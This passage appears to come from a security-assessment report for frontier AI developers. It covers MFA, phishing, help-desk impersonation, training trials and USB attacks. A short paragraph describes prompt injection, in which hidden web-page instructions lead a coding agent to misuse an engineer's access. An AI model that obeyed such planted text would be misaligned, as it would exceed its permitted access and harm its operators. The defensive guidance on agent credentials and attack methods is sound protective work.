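Shared accounts undermine most of the other practices. If six researchers use one login called "cluster-admin", nobody can tell from the logs which of them copied a checkpoint, and a researcher who leaves still knows the password. Shared computers cause similar problems when someone walks away from an open session. Individual accounts solve these problems, but they can't stop people from lending their logins.

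Most attacks on accounts are crude. *Digital Defense Report 2025* found that more than 97% of attacks on identities were password attacks, according to The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks*. Many are password spraying, in which an attacker tries one common password on thousands of accounts so that no account has enough failed logins to be locked.

The Code calls for "strong password enforcement" but doesn't define it. A good yardstick is SP 800-63B, the login rules that NIST, the US standards agency, writes for federal agencies. The current edition, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues), dates from July 2025. Its chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires a password to have at least 15 characters if it is the only proof of identity and at least eight if it is part of MFA. The system must also reject common and leaked passwords,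 allow password managers, and disable a login method after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts.

Under the same NIST rules, a system must not require passwords to mix capitals, digits and symbols. It also must not force people to change passwords at regular intervals, such as every 90 days, though it must force a change after evidence of a compromise. People tend to respond to regular forced changes by choosing a simple password and changing one character.

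Access management tools apply these rules from one place. They typically include a central directory of accounts, a single login service and software that grants administrator rights for a few hours at a time. They are the best defence against forgotten accounts, because disabling one directory entry can shut a departing employee out of everything. But because access is centralised, an attacker who takes over the login service, or steals the key it uses to sign tokens, can pose as anyone in the company.

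### Why a hardware key defeats a relayed login

An attacker can steal even a long, unique password by getting its owner to type it into a fake login page. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) therefore requires a second proof of identity, usually one of four kinds. A text message delivers a short code. An authenticator app calculates a code from the time and a secret it shares with the login service. A push approval asks the user to confirm the login on a phone. A hardware key or passkey signs a challenge with a private key stored on a separate device or on the user's phone or laptop.

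Attackers get past login codes by relaying them. The victim follows a link to a page on the attacker's server that looks like the company's login page. The server forwards the victim's password and code to the real service, which accepts them because they are genuine and returns a session token, the data that keeps a browser logged in. The attacker keeps the token. Daily Security Review's *Microsoft: AiTM Phishing Hit 35,000 Users in 26 Countries* describes a campaign that worked this way. Push approvals can fail similarly, because the victim is expecting the request and approves it.

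Unlike the code, a hardware key's signature contains information about the page where the victim used it. During registration, the hardware key creates a key pair for one address, such as login.example.com, and the login service stores the public half. At each later login, the browser itself supplies the address of the page it is connected to. If the victim is on a fake page at login-example.net, the browser won't let that page use the credential for login.example.com, so the attacker has nothing to relay. Even if the attacker obtained a signature made for the fake address, the real service would reject it. Both protections work even if the user doesn't notice that the page is fake. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026) explains that passkeys work the same way.

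NIST recognises this method as phishing-resistant. It also recognises a stricter method called channel binding, in which the signature covers one specific encrypted connection. Channel binding works even if the attacker has fraudulently obtained a web certificate for the company's real address. A gateway can use it by requiring the laptop's device certificate for every connection.

*An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026) reviews known and new attacks on passkeys and concludes that passkeys are largely phishing-resistant, because successful attacks take substantial effort and resources. State agencies are capable of both, so passkeys may be less effective for a developer whose Security Goal includes defending against them.

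Most attackers will look for a way to avoid the key. If an account still accepts text messages as a backup, they can use the fake page to claim that the key has failed and ask for a code. They may also use social engineering over the phone to get the help desk to register a new key.

Attackers can also steal the session token after a secure login. Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025) concluded from Microsoft's figures that attackers get past MFA ten times as often by stealing tokens with malware as by using fake login pages. A better second factor can't prevent malware from stealing tokens, but short sessions and a rule that only company-managed laptops may log in help somewhat.

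NIST's rules reflect these differences:

- Text messages are a "restricted" method, which an organisation may use only after assessing and accepting the risk.
- Push approvals are acceptable only if the user carries a code from one device to the other. Attackers had learned to send requests until a tired user tapped yes.
- At the middle of three assurance levels in NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, a service must offer a phishing-resistant option, and federal agencies must make their staff use one.
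- At the top level, phishing resistance is compulsory and the private key must be impossible to export, which rules out passkeys that sync between devices. Users must log in again at least every 12 hours, and should have to after 15 minutes of inactivity.

The top level is a sensible requirement for anyone who can access model weights or administer the cloud accounts that hold them. Synced passkeys are probably good enough for the rest of the staff.

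### What the field studies measured

Two large studies, by Google and Microsoft, measured how well MFA works against real attackers. When a login looks suspicious, Google issues a challenge, which is a request for further proof of identity. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) searched Google's login records from February to May 2018 for attempted hijackings and counted how often the hijacker passed the challenge. The records showed 300,000 challenges to bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers who had singled out their victims.

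*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) studied Microsoft business accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample by hand, and the researchers scaled up the results to all accounts. They estimated that attackers had taken over 1.0071% of accounts without multifactor authentication (MFA) and 0.0079% of those with it, a reduction in risk of 99.22%. In a separate sample, attackers had tried to use the leaked passwords of 7,861 accounts with MFA. MFA failed in 1.44% of those cases.

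| Second proof | Phishing blocked, Doerfler and colleagues | Targeted attacks blocked, Doerfler and colleagues | Failure rate with a leaked password, Meyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text message | 96% | 76% | 1.66% |
| App code | 94% | Too few cases | 0.99% |
| Push approval | 99% | 90% | 0.97% |
| Hardware key | 100%, give or take 28 points | 2 of 2 | Not reported |

The column on targeted attacks is the most relevant to a frontier developer. Text message challenges failed to stop almost a quarter of them. Doerfler and colleagues suggest that push approvals did better partly because they show the location and type of the device trying to log in. Their figures slightly overstate how well every method worked, because they counted a challenge as a success if the hijacker skipped it and tried another. More than a third of phishers who faced a text message challenge skipped it in this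 way.

The Microsoft estimate depends heavily on how the researchers scaled up the reviewed cases. Reviewers confirmed 1,525 takeovers of accounts with MFA and 15,195 of accounts without it, a ratio of about one to ten. The researchers estimated that the reviews had captured about 2.6% of all takeovers of accounts with MFA but 0.2% of the others. Dividing the counts by those shares changes the ratio to about one to 119. The correction is reasonable in principle, but a modest error in either share would noticeably change the result. Companies that turn on MFA may also be more careful in other ways, so MFA may not account for the whole difference.

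The failure rate with leaked passwords is more useful for planning. If attackers had working passwords for 100 employees and each attempt had an independent 1.44% chance of getting past MFA, they would have about a 77% chance of getting into at least one account.

Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) repeats the claim that MFA can block over 99% of attacks on identities. That average can hide a high failure rate against less common attacks. If 97% of attacks are password guesses and MFA stops all of them, it could fail against a third of the rest and still block 99% overall.

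There is less direct evidence on hardware keys and passkeys. *Security Friction Quotient for Zero Trust Identity Policy with Empirical Validation* (2025) reports a 12-week passkey rollout to 1,200 users with no account takeovers. At the rates Meyer and colleagues estimated, such a group would be expected to have six or seven takeovers without MFA but only about 0.05 with ordinary MFA, so the rollout can't show that passkeys are safer than codes. It does suggest that they are practical, since help-desk tickets fell from 12.8 to 0.6 per 100 users a week. The main reason to prefer hardware keys is still how they work, which is a strong reason in the case of relayed logins.

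### Zero trust

Older corporate networks checked users once, at the entrance, and then let them try to reach any system inside. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020) assumes that an attacker is already inside. It defines zero trust as a set of ideas for deciding each access request accurately, and with the fewest privileges needed, on a network treated as compromised. A zero trust architecture is a company's plan for putting those ideas into practice. The policy engine decides whether to grant access, the policy administrator opens or closes the connection, and the policy enforcement point, such as the gateway in the engineer's login, sits between the user and the resource.

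Zero trust architecture aims to stop an intruder from moving from one system to the next. A hacker who takes over a receptionist's laptop does not gain access to the training cluster just by being on the office network. SP 800-207 lists the remaining risks, including stolen credentials and tampering with the policy engine. The protection also depends on the access rules. If the rule for a cluster is "any employee on a managed laptop", the gateway will check every request and still admit the receptionist.

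802.1X is still useful on most networks because old file servers, building controls and the management ports of storage systems often give access to any machine that can reach them. It adds little where being on the network gives a person no access to anything, as zero trust intends. That could be true of an office that offers only an internet connection, and a developer with such an office might have a case for replacing 802.1X with another measure.

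### Logins without a person

Most of these measures are designed for people logging in, but in a training cluster programs log in far more often. A scheduler starts jobs, a backup tool copies checkpoints and a monitoring service reads logs, each with its own service account. A program can't touch a hardware key, so it usually authenticates with an access key, a long string that works from anywhere until someone revokes it. This is in effect a password with no second factor. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* names service accounts and other non-human identities as a particular gap in MFA coverage.

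Access keys also leak easily. Programmers paste them into code, where everyone with access to the repository can read them, and deleting the line leaves the key in the repository's history. Programmers also store keys in environment variables, the settings that a program reads when it starts. In November 2026, intruders misused internal credentials at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, to access some customers' environment variables, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026). Deleting a copy of a leaked key doesn't disable the key, so its owner has to revoke it at the service that issued it.

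It is better to have no permanent keys. Cloud platforms can identify a program by the machine it runs on or the job it is part of, and issue it a credential that expires within the hour, so a thief has little time to use a stolen copy. Where an old system needs a permanent key, the developer can restrict the key to one task and one network address, and scan its own code for copies.

Cloud consoles are the web pages from which administrators control rented machines and storage. They are on the public internet, so 802.1X and guest networks do not protect them. A developer should require staff to log in to every console through the company's own login service, using a managed laptop. Each cloud account also has a root user with full permissions, and companies usually keep a few emergency accounts in case the login service fails. These accounts are designed to bypass the normal checks, so they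 need to be protected with hardware keys kept in a safe, and any use of the accounts needs to trigger an alert.

AI agents are harder to classify. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026) counts them among the identities a company has to control. A coding agent often runs in an engineer's open session with all the engineer's permissions, and the logs may not distinguish the agent's actions from the engineer's. NIST's top level requires a deliberate act at login, such as touching the key, partly so that software can't log in unnoticed. But an agent that starts after the touch can still use the access it granted. The agent may then misuse that access by mistake, or because someone hid instructions in a web page it read.

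An agent therefore needs its own account, with fewer permissions than the engineer's and an expiry time that matches the task. The developer can also keep credentials out of the agent's reach by having it send requests to a separate program, which checks each request, adds the access key and forwards the request. Because the agent never has the key, it can't reveal it if manipulated, though it can still make bad requests.

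### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies because it considered the model too capable at hacking for general release. Outsiders gained access to it in April 2026 and, according to Bloomberg, had been using it since the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they belonged to a private Discord channel, and one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and had valid credentials.

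The group still had to find the model. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that they guessed its online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. They had learned the naming pattern from data stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI. The attackers had breached Mercor through a compromised open-source tool called LiteLLM.

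Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos model through a supplier's environment and had found no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026) relayed Bloomberg's report that the group involved still had access. The accounts describe people using the model, not copying its weights.

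If the reports are accurate, the contractor's login gave access to a model the contractor had no permission to use, and the main obstacle was finding its address, which outsiders could guess. A hardware key would have made little difference, because the contractor could presumably have passed any login check. Under a zero trust policy, the system would have checked the account against a list of people approved to use Mythos and denied access. Tying the login to one managed laptop would also have made it harder to share with friends. Both measures have to cover suppliers' systems, where a developer often has less control and information.

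### What an assessor should ask to see

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant MFA protects 99.97% of the company's user/device pairs. A frontier developer should be able to produce a similar figure from its login service on the day an assessor asks for it.

The assessor then needs to know what Microsoft's figure leaves out. It counts pairs of users and devices, so it presumably excludes service accounts and access keys. It also doesn't show whether a protected account accepts a text message as a backup way to sign in. At a company with 20,000 user-device pairs, the unprotected 0.03% would be six pairs, which is too many if one belongs to a cloud administrator.

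Useful evidence includes:

- the share of staff and contractor accounts that accept only phishing-resistant logins, with a separate figure for accounts that can reach weights
- every exception, with its owner, reason and end date
- every service account, access key and AI agent, with its owner, permissions, age and last use
- every socket and wireless network that admits devices without a certificate
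- the time between the last 20 departures, including contractors', and the closure of those people's accounts
- the name of the person who approves changes to the access policy

The need for a named owner of the access policy is easy to overlook. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) examined what frontier developers publish about their controls and found a good deal about access controls and monitoring but no named owner. Developers may well have such a person internally. If they don't, individually reasonable exceptions can add up until much of the company can reach a cluster, even though nobody decided that it should.

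The assessor can check some of these controls in an afternoon by plugging an unregistered laptop into a meeting-room socket, trying to reach an internal server from the guest Wi-Fi and asking an engineer to log in without the hardware key. The list of exceptions takes longer to check but is usually worth reading. An entry such as "Robotics lab, 14 shared workstations, password only, replacements due March 31" describes a problem that someone is fixing. If an entry reads "Legacy backup account, can't support MFA", is dated 2023 and has no owner, the assessor should ask whether that account can read the model checkpoints.

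## Reducing the risk of social engineering

The second objective in Appendix 4.1 of the Code is to reduce the risk of social engineering. The only measure the European Commission's text lists for it is filtering email for suspicious attachments, links and other phishing attempts. Email filtering would not stop a criminal who phones the help desk and poses as a researcher with a lost laptop.

A filter alone is probably enough only for a developer whose likely attackers all use only email, and there is no obvious example of one. A signatory could argue otherwise, because the objective is only to reduce risk and other parts of Appendix 4 address some of what a filter misses. For example, MFA makes a phished password less useful, and Appendix 4.4 requires training on insider threats. But none of these measures stops a help desk from registering a new hardware key for an impostor, and under the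 Code's recitals, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art.

### How an email filter decides

Suppose a message reaches a developer's mail server and appears to come from a professor at example.edu. A typical filter handles it roughly like this:

1. The server looks up which machines may send mail for the domain in the message's return address, which readers rarely see. The domain's owner publishes this list in DNS, the internet's address directory. This check is SPF (Sender Policy Framework).
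2. The server verifies a cryptographic signature on the message, using a public key that the signing domain also publishes. This is DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), and it fails if anyone has altered the signed parts on the way.
3. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires at least one of those checks to pass for the domain in the visible "From" address. Without it, attackers could pass SPF with a domain of their own while displaying the professor's address. The university's DMARC policy asks the server to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.
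4. The filter checks the sender's reputation, such as how old the domain is, whether it has sent spam before and whether anyone at the company has written to it.
5. It opens attachments in an isolated virtual machine to see what they do, and it follows links. Many filters also rewrite links so that they can check the page again when the reader clicks.
6. A classifier combines all this with the wording of the message into a score. Depending on the score, the filter delivers the message, adds a warning, holds it or blocks it.

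*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) describes a further step after delivery, in which security analysts examine messages that employees report, add the senders and links to blocklists, and adjust the filter.

A developer should also publish a "reject" policy for every domain it owns, including those that never send mail. This makes it much harder to forge the developer's exact address in messages to its staff, suppliers and customers. Many organisations start with the policy "none", which only collects reports, and never change it.

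### What gets through

Email authentication shows which domain sent a message, but not whether the sender is honest. An attacker who registers examp1e.edu can set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for it and pass all three. Proofpoint's *Fraud Trends* lists this method and two others: putting a trusted name in front of an unrelated address, and setting a reply address that differs from the sender's. A message from a professor's hijacked account is even harder to catch, because the domain, the signature and the past correspondence are all genuine.

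Attackers can also misuse legitimate services. OffSeq's *Cybersecurity firms targeted by fraudulent OpenAI organization invites* reports that attackers created OpenAI workspaces in the names of real companies and invited those companies' employees, apparently to get them to type confidential material into chats. If OpenAI's own system sends the invitations, they will normally pass every authentication check.

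Link scanners can also miss scams. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a scam whose first page showed only a button marked "Update payment", with the forms for personal and card details on later pages. A scanner that doesn't press the button finds nothing suspicious.

Messages with no link or attachment may be the hardest to filter. An attacker's polite question about someone's research looks the same as a student's. The attacker can wait for a reply and send the malicious file later, when the filter has a record of friendly correspondence between the two addresses.

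### Two illustrations with invented numbers

If a developer receives 1,000,000 emails a month, of which 1,000 are phishing, a very good filter might catch 99% of the phishing and wrongly hold 0.1% of the legitimate mail. It would stop 990 phishing messages and let 10 through, but it would also hold 999 legitimate messages. About half of the quarantined messages would be legitimate, so employees would get used to releasing them.

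The developer could make the filter stricter. If it then caught 99.9% of phishing and wrongly held 1% of good mail, it would let through only one phishing message but hold 9,990 good ones. Few companies would accept that. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) note in *Phishing in Organizations* that companies often keep filters permissive to avoid false alarms.

HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health, with some 23,000 employees, receives about 30 million emails a month and that its filter blocks half of them. Even at a 99.9% success rate, about 15,000 potentially malicious messages a month could still get through.

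Filters are best at stopping bulk campaigns, which they can recognise from thousands of copies, so messages written for one person make up a larger share of what gets through than of what is sent. A vendor's overall catch rate is therefore a poor measure of how well its filter stops targeted attacks.

In the second illustration, a determined attacker gets 20 targeted messages past the filter over a year, and each has a 10% chance of success. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9^20, or 12%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%.

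Halving the number of messages reduces that chance to 65%, and halving each message's chance of success reduces it to 64%. Both are worthwhile, but the attacker will still probably succeed. The calculation treats the messages as independent, which overstates the risk if the first recipient reports the attack and the security team removes the other copies. It is still safest to assume that someone will eventually be fooled, and to make sure, in large part through phishing-resistant MFA, that fooling one employee isn't enough to reach the model weights.

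### Phishing at AI developers

OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes the best-documented case. In May 2024, an outside source told the company that a suspected China-based group was emailing some of its employees. The attackers posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Opening the shortcut inside would have displayed a list of plausible error messages while installing software that let the attackers run commands, take screenshots and copy data. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) had earlier described what appears to be the same campaign, which targeted fewer than ten people.

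OpenAI found that its existing controls had kept the messages out of employees' corporate inboxes, so the measure listed in the Code worked in this case. But the attackers had also written to employees' personal accounts, which a company's filter doesn't cover. They had also asked ChatGPT for attachment names that filters wouldn't block, variations on a job recruitment message, and help with code that sends text messages, so at least some of their plans evidently went beyond email.

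Later attackers have posed as employees of AI developers. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that a China-aligned group impersonated an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal the logins of AI policy experts. РБК-Україна's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* adds that in February 2026 the fake Anthropic executive asked a think-tank analyst for feedback on the military use of Claude, then tried to steal the analyst's login as they corresponded. The group also sent lawyers invitations to a fictitious advisory committee, attaching malware only to later messages. Proofpoint, the security company that exposed the campaign, had not confirmed any break-ins.

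These targets worked at think tanks, law firms and universities, but a developer should expect attackers to approach its own staff in the same way. Its policy team corresponds with such people, and an attacker who hijacked a correspondent's account could write to the developer from a trusted address.

### Calls to the help desk

Help desks restore access for people who have lost it, which makes them a natural target. The criminals known as Scattered Spider often phone a company's help desk, pose as an employee and ask for a password or MFA reset. According to figures cited by Rozema and Davis, the group compromised 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organisations in 2022 and 2023, and cost the casino company MGM Resorts alone about $100 million.

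Many help desks ask callers for a date of birth, an employee number or a manager's name. Attackers can find all of these in leaked databases or on LinkedIn. A safer procedure for replacing a lost hardware key would be:

1. The agent ends the call and rings back on the number in the personnel system, but not if someone changed that number in the past month.
2. The agent contacts the employee's manager through the company directory and asks whether the request is genuine.
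3. Someone checks the employee's face against an identity document. For accounts that can reach model weights or administer cloud systems, this happens in person.
4. The agent ends all of the employee's open sessions and issues a code that works once and can only register a new key. The system notifies every device already linked to the account.

Each step can catch an attacker who gets past another. A criminal who persuades a phone company to transfer the employee's number will receive the call-back, but the manager may see the employee at the next desk and realize that someone else is calling. A developer can also avoid most of these calls by giving each employee two hardware keys and keeping the spare in a safe.

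The procedure only works if support agents never let a caller persuade them to skip it. Callers often claim to be an executive about to board a plane, and the agent may be a modestly paid contractor. Management has to promise in advance that agents won't be punished for refusing, and keep that promise even when the caller really is an executive and is angry about it.

### Cloned voices and video

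Software can imitate a voice from a short recording, and well-known researchers have hours of talks and podcasts online. In 2024, Hong Kong police said that an employee of a multinational company, later identified as the engineering firm Arup, had transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of an earlier email but found the call convincing.

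Faked voices and faces keep improving, so employees shouldn't have to judge whether a caller is real. No call, however convincing, should be enough to authorise a payment, a login reset or a transfer of model weights. The employee should hang up and call the person back on a number from the company directory. For the most sensitive actions, a second person should also have to approve the request in a system that both of them log in to with hardware keys, so that an attacker would have to fool two people and get past two logins.

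### Texts, chats and flattering strangers

The company's email filter can't scan texts, WhatsApp messages, LinkedIn messages or personal email sent to employees, so the developer has to limit the harm they can do. It can accept work logins only from managed laptops, block known phishing sites on those laptops and make sure that IT staff never send login links by text, so that any such text is suspicious.

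Work chat is easier to control. By default, some chat services let anyone outside the company start a conversation, sometimes under a name like "IT Support". A developer can allow outside contacts only from approved organisations and clearly label those contacts as external.

Researchers are used to hearing from strangers about jobs, papers and joint projects, and attackers exploit this. Cluley (2026), in *Invited to a "job interview" with Netflix or OpenAI?*, describes fake recruiters who impersonated more than 30 well-known brands to steal Google passwords. A "coding test" or shared repository can also carry malware. Employees should confirm a stranger's identity through the university or company the stranger claims to represent, and should run unfamiliar code only in a disposable virtual machine that has no access to company systems. (An impostor may also apply for a job at the developer,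 which calls for different checks.)

Employees may be reluctant to report a suspicious recruiter because doing so could show their manager that they were looking for another job. A developer therefore needs a confidential reporting channel that bypasses managers.

Some social engineering happens face to face. NDTV Profit's *Sex, Bribes And Spies*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI's security briefings include a scenario in which a stranger befriends an employee at a playground and gradually turns the conversation from their children to the employee's job. Staff at Anthropic and Google have reportedly received similar warnings. Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also hired from the CIA to counter foreign spies.

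### What AI changes

Phishing attackers used to have to choose between sending one clumsy message to a million people and spending hours researching one person to write something convincing. Language models make the second approach much faster.

In 2024, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested AI phishing on 101 participants, using an AI system to look people up online and write to them. Of those who received fully automated messages, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. The groups were too small to show that AI and the experts were equally effective, and the participants had signed up for a study, so the click rates wouldn't carry over to a company. But the gap between personalised messages and spam was large, and models have improved a great deal since.

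Google's threat researchers, quoted in KnowBe4's *Nation-State Threat Actors Incorporate AI to Streamline Attacks* (2026), warn that state-backed attackers now use models for "rapport-building phishing", in which the model keeps up a believable conversation over many messages. OpenAI's *Phishing and scripting support* (2025) describes accounts that OpenAI banned for using ChatGPT to support phishing and coding. The users showed signs of working for Chinese intelligence and were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry.

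In the 2024 case, OpenAI concluded that its model hadn't given the attackers abilities they couldn't have found elsewhere. That may be true of each message, but it doesn't account for how many more messages a model could let attackers send. If a targeted message takes a tenth as much effort to write, the 20 messages in the second illustration could become 200. With a 2% chance of success per message, the attacker would then have a 98% chance that at least one succeeds.

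Employees have long learned to look for spelling mistakes and odd phrasing as signs of a fraudulent message, but a good AI model doesn't produce them. It is more useful to teach employees which requests are dangerous, whoever seems to be asking.

### Does training work?

Three large randomised trials have compared trained employees with untrained ones. Lain and colleagues at ETH Zurich worked with a logistics and finance company. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at UC San Diego Health. Rozema and Davis studied an American financial technology firm.

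| Trial | Employees | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues | 14,733, with 8 test emails each over 15 months | A training page after each failed test, or none | 3,593 clicks in the training group, 3,087 in the other |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789, with monthly test emails for 8 months | Four kinds of training page after a click, or an error page | Click rate 1.7 percentage points lower with training |
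| Rozema and Davis | 12,511, with one test email each | A lecture, a lecture with exercises, or neither | 10.5% clicked with training, 9.8% without |

In the ETH trial, the group with the training page clicked 16% more often. One possible reason is that the page falsely reassured people. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, but only 151 of the 1,000 people surveyed gave complete answers, so this is weak evidence at best. The training was also voluntary, so the results don't show what compulsory training would do.

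Ho and colleagues found that training had a small benefit, probably limited by the fact that more than half of the visits to the training pages lasted less than ten seconds. Employees who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later tests, though people who finish such sessions may be more careful anyway. The health system's compulsory annual training made no measurable difference. People who had completed it within the past month did about as well as those who were overdue.

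The third trial is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the untrained group had only 462 people. Its estimate for that group could easily be off by two or three percentage points, so the trial can't rule out a benefit as small as the one in San Diego. Its results also suggest that training might help most with the hardest lures, which are the ones a frontier developer should worry about, but that finding depends on even fewer untrained people. *Does Phishing Training Work?*, a poster that seems to cover roughly the first 4,000 employees in the same trial, states that interactive training raised reporting by 37%. The increase was smaller in the full sample, where 9.9% of that group reported the test email, against 8.9% of the untrained group, a difference that could be due to chance.

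The ETH group's follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), tested different kinds of training. As Ho and colleagues summarise it, training helped a little, but so did emails that only warned of consequences for failing future tests. Most of the benefit of training may come from reminding people that phishing exists.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined repeat clicking on test phishing emails among 19,341 university employees. Employees who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for the others. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people or their jobs, but clicking and then seeing the training page also seemed to raise the chance of clicking again, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Training pages that appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb, or that urged people to report suspicious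 messages, largely removed this effect. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the data can't show what would have happened without one.

In the second illustration, training that lowered each message's chance of success by 1.7 percentage points, from 10% to 8.3%, would lower the attacker's overall chance from 88% to 82%, which makes it a minor defence.

Warning banners worked far better. Lain and colleagues added a short banner to some of the test emails saying that the message looked suspicious, and clicks fell by 64%. A longer banner listing the reasons did no better. The company put these banners only on its own tests, so some employees may have learned that a banner meant a test. A filter can also add banners only to messages it already flags as suspicious. Still, banners are cheap to add, and people see them while deciding whether to click.

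### The case for and against simulated phishing

Companies that sell phishing simulations report much better results. SecurityBrief's *Security training cuts phishing risk by 86% globally in a year* (2025) relays figures from KnowBe4, a training vendor, covering 14.5 million users. Initially, 33.1% interacted with a test email, and the rate fell by 86% after a year of training. But the headline comparison has no untrained group, and click rates also depend on the email used. In San Diego, they ranged from 1.8% for a fake password notice to 30.8% for a fake change to the vacation policy. Switching from the second email to the first could cut a company's click rate by about 94% without any training.

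Better reasons to run simulations are that they give employees practice using the report button and let the security team rehearse its response. They can also show which departments need more technical protection.

However, simulations take up time and can damage trust. At the ETH group's partner company, a fake message from the chief executive caused so much confusion that the company withdrew it. Simulations also don't test the email filter, because the security team has to set it to let the test emails through. And if managers get a bonus for low click rates, someone will choose lures that are easy to spot.

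A developer should probably run a few phishing simulations a year, use them mainly to give staff practice in reporting suspicious messages, and not punish anyone for clicking. It shouldn't count them as a main defence.

### What to measure besides clicks

The click rate from a phishing test means little unless the assessor knows how hard the lure was to detect. NIST's Phish Scale rates a test email by how many visible clues of phishing it contains and how well its story fits the recipient's work. Rozema and Davis found click rates of 7.0% for easy lures and 15.0% for hard ones. AI-written messages with no visible clues may make the scale less useful, but it is still better than no rating.

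Reporting is a better thing to measure, because one report can protect everyone else who received the message. In the ETH trial, about 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. In the trial's last five months, employees' reports uncovered 252 real phishing campaigns that had got past the filter. After automatic sorting, the IT department examined only about 1.5 messages a day by hand. Employees who got positive feedback on their reports went on to report more.

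Rozema and Davis suggest checking whether someone reports a lure before anyone clicks on it. In their trial, this happened with 9 of the 17 lures that were both reported and clicked. In those 9 cases, the first report typically came about half an hour before the first click, so the security team would need to remove the other copies within minutes, preferably automatically.

This works less well against a small, targeted attack. Suppose nine people receive a message, as may have happened at OpenAI. Fortra's *2025 Phishing Simulation Benchmark Report* (2025) gives an average reporting rate of 10.5%. If each recipient has that chance of reporting the message, the chance that at least one does is 63%. At the 22% rate that Lain and colleagues measured among office workers who use computers all day, it is 89%.

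An assessor could therefore ask for:

- the DMARC policy of every domain the developer owns
- the filter's results on targeted messages, separately from bulk phishing
- the difficulty of each simulated lure, with the click and report rates
- the time from the first report to the removal of the last copy
- the records of the last 20 login resets, showing who checked the person's identity and how
- the number of suspicious calls, texts and recruiters that employees reported in the past year

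If a frontier developer with several thousand employees receives no reports of attempted social engineering, it is far more likely that employees don't know where to report attempts than that nobody has made any.

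## Controlling portable devices and malware

The third objective in Appendix 4.1 of the Code covers malware infection and malicious use of portable devices, but the European Commission's text lists only a removable-media policy for meeting it. Such a policy addresses device misuse and only a small part of the malware risk, because most malware now arrives over the internet or by email. To meet the whole objective, a developer also has to control which programs can run on its machines.

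### What comes in and what goes out

In the simplest attack, someone opens an infected file on a USB stick. Some files do harm even if nobody opens them, because computers often generate previews when someone connects a drive. *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find* (Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues) mentions a 2013 flaw in the design program SketchUp that let an attacker's code run when the computer generated a preview.

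A USB device can also compromise a computer without carrying an infected file. When plugged in, the device reports its type, and the computer normally accepts that report. In 2014, researchers showed that an attacker can reprogram the controller chip in a USB stick so that the stick registers as a keyboard. Within seconds, it can then type commands that, for example, open a command window and download a program. A stick that registers as a network card can intercept the computer's traffic. Scanning the stick's files for viruses doesn't detect the malicious instructions, because they are in the controller. Software that only blocks USB storage doesn't help either, because the stick doesn't register as storage.

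An insider or intruder can also use a portable drive to take data out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A fast external drive can write about one gigabyte a second, so copying the model takes about 17 minutes. A cheap USB stick that writes 100 megabytes a second takes about 2 hours and 47 minutes.

The 17-minute figure assumes that the thief plugs the drive into the machine that holds the weights. A thief who uses a laptop must first copy the weights over the network, which takes at least 2 hours and 13 minutes on an ordinary one-gigabit office connection, and longer if the developer limits how fast weights can leave its servers. Port control is therefore most urgent in the data centre. Appendix 4.2 of the Code lists alerts for copying weights to an unmanaged device, but an alert prevents theft only if someone can act on it before the thief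 leaves with the drive.

### Do people plug in drives they find?

In April 2015, Tischer and colleagues dropped 297 USB sticks at 30 places on the University of Illinois campus to see whether people would open the files on them. Some sticks were unlabelled, and others had keys, a return address or a label such as "confidential". The files were web pages that loaded an image from the researchers' server, so the researchers could see when someone opened one.

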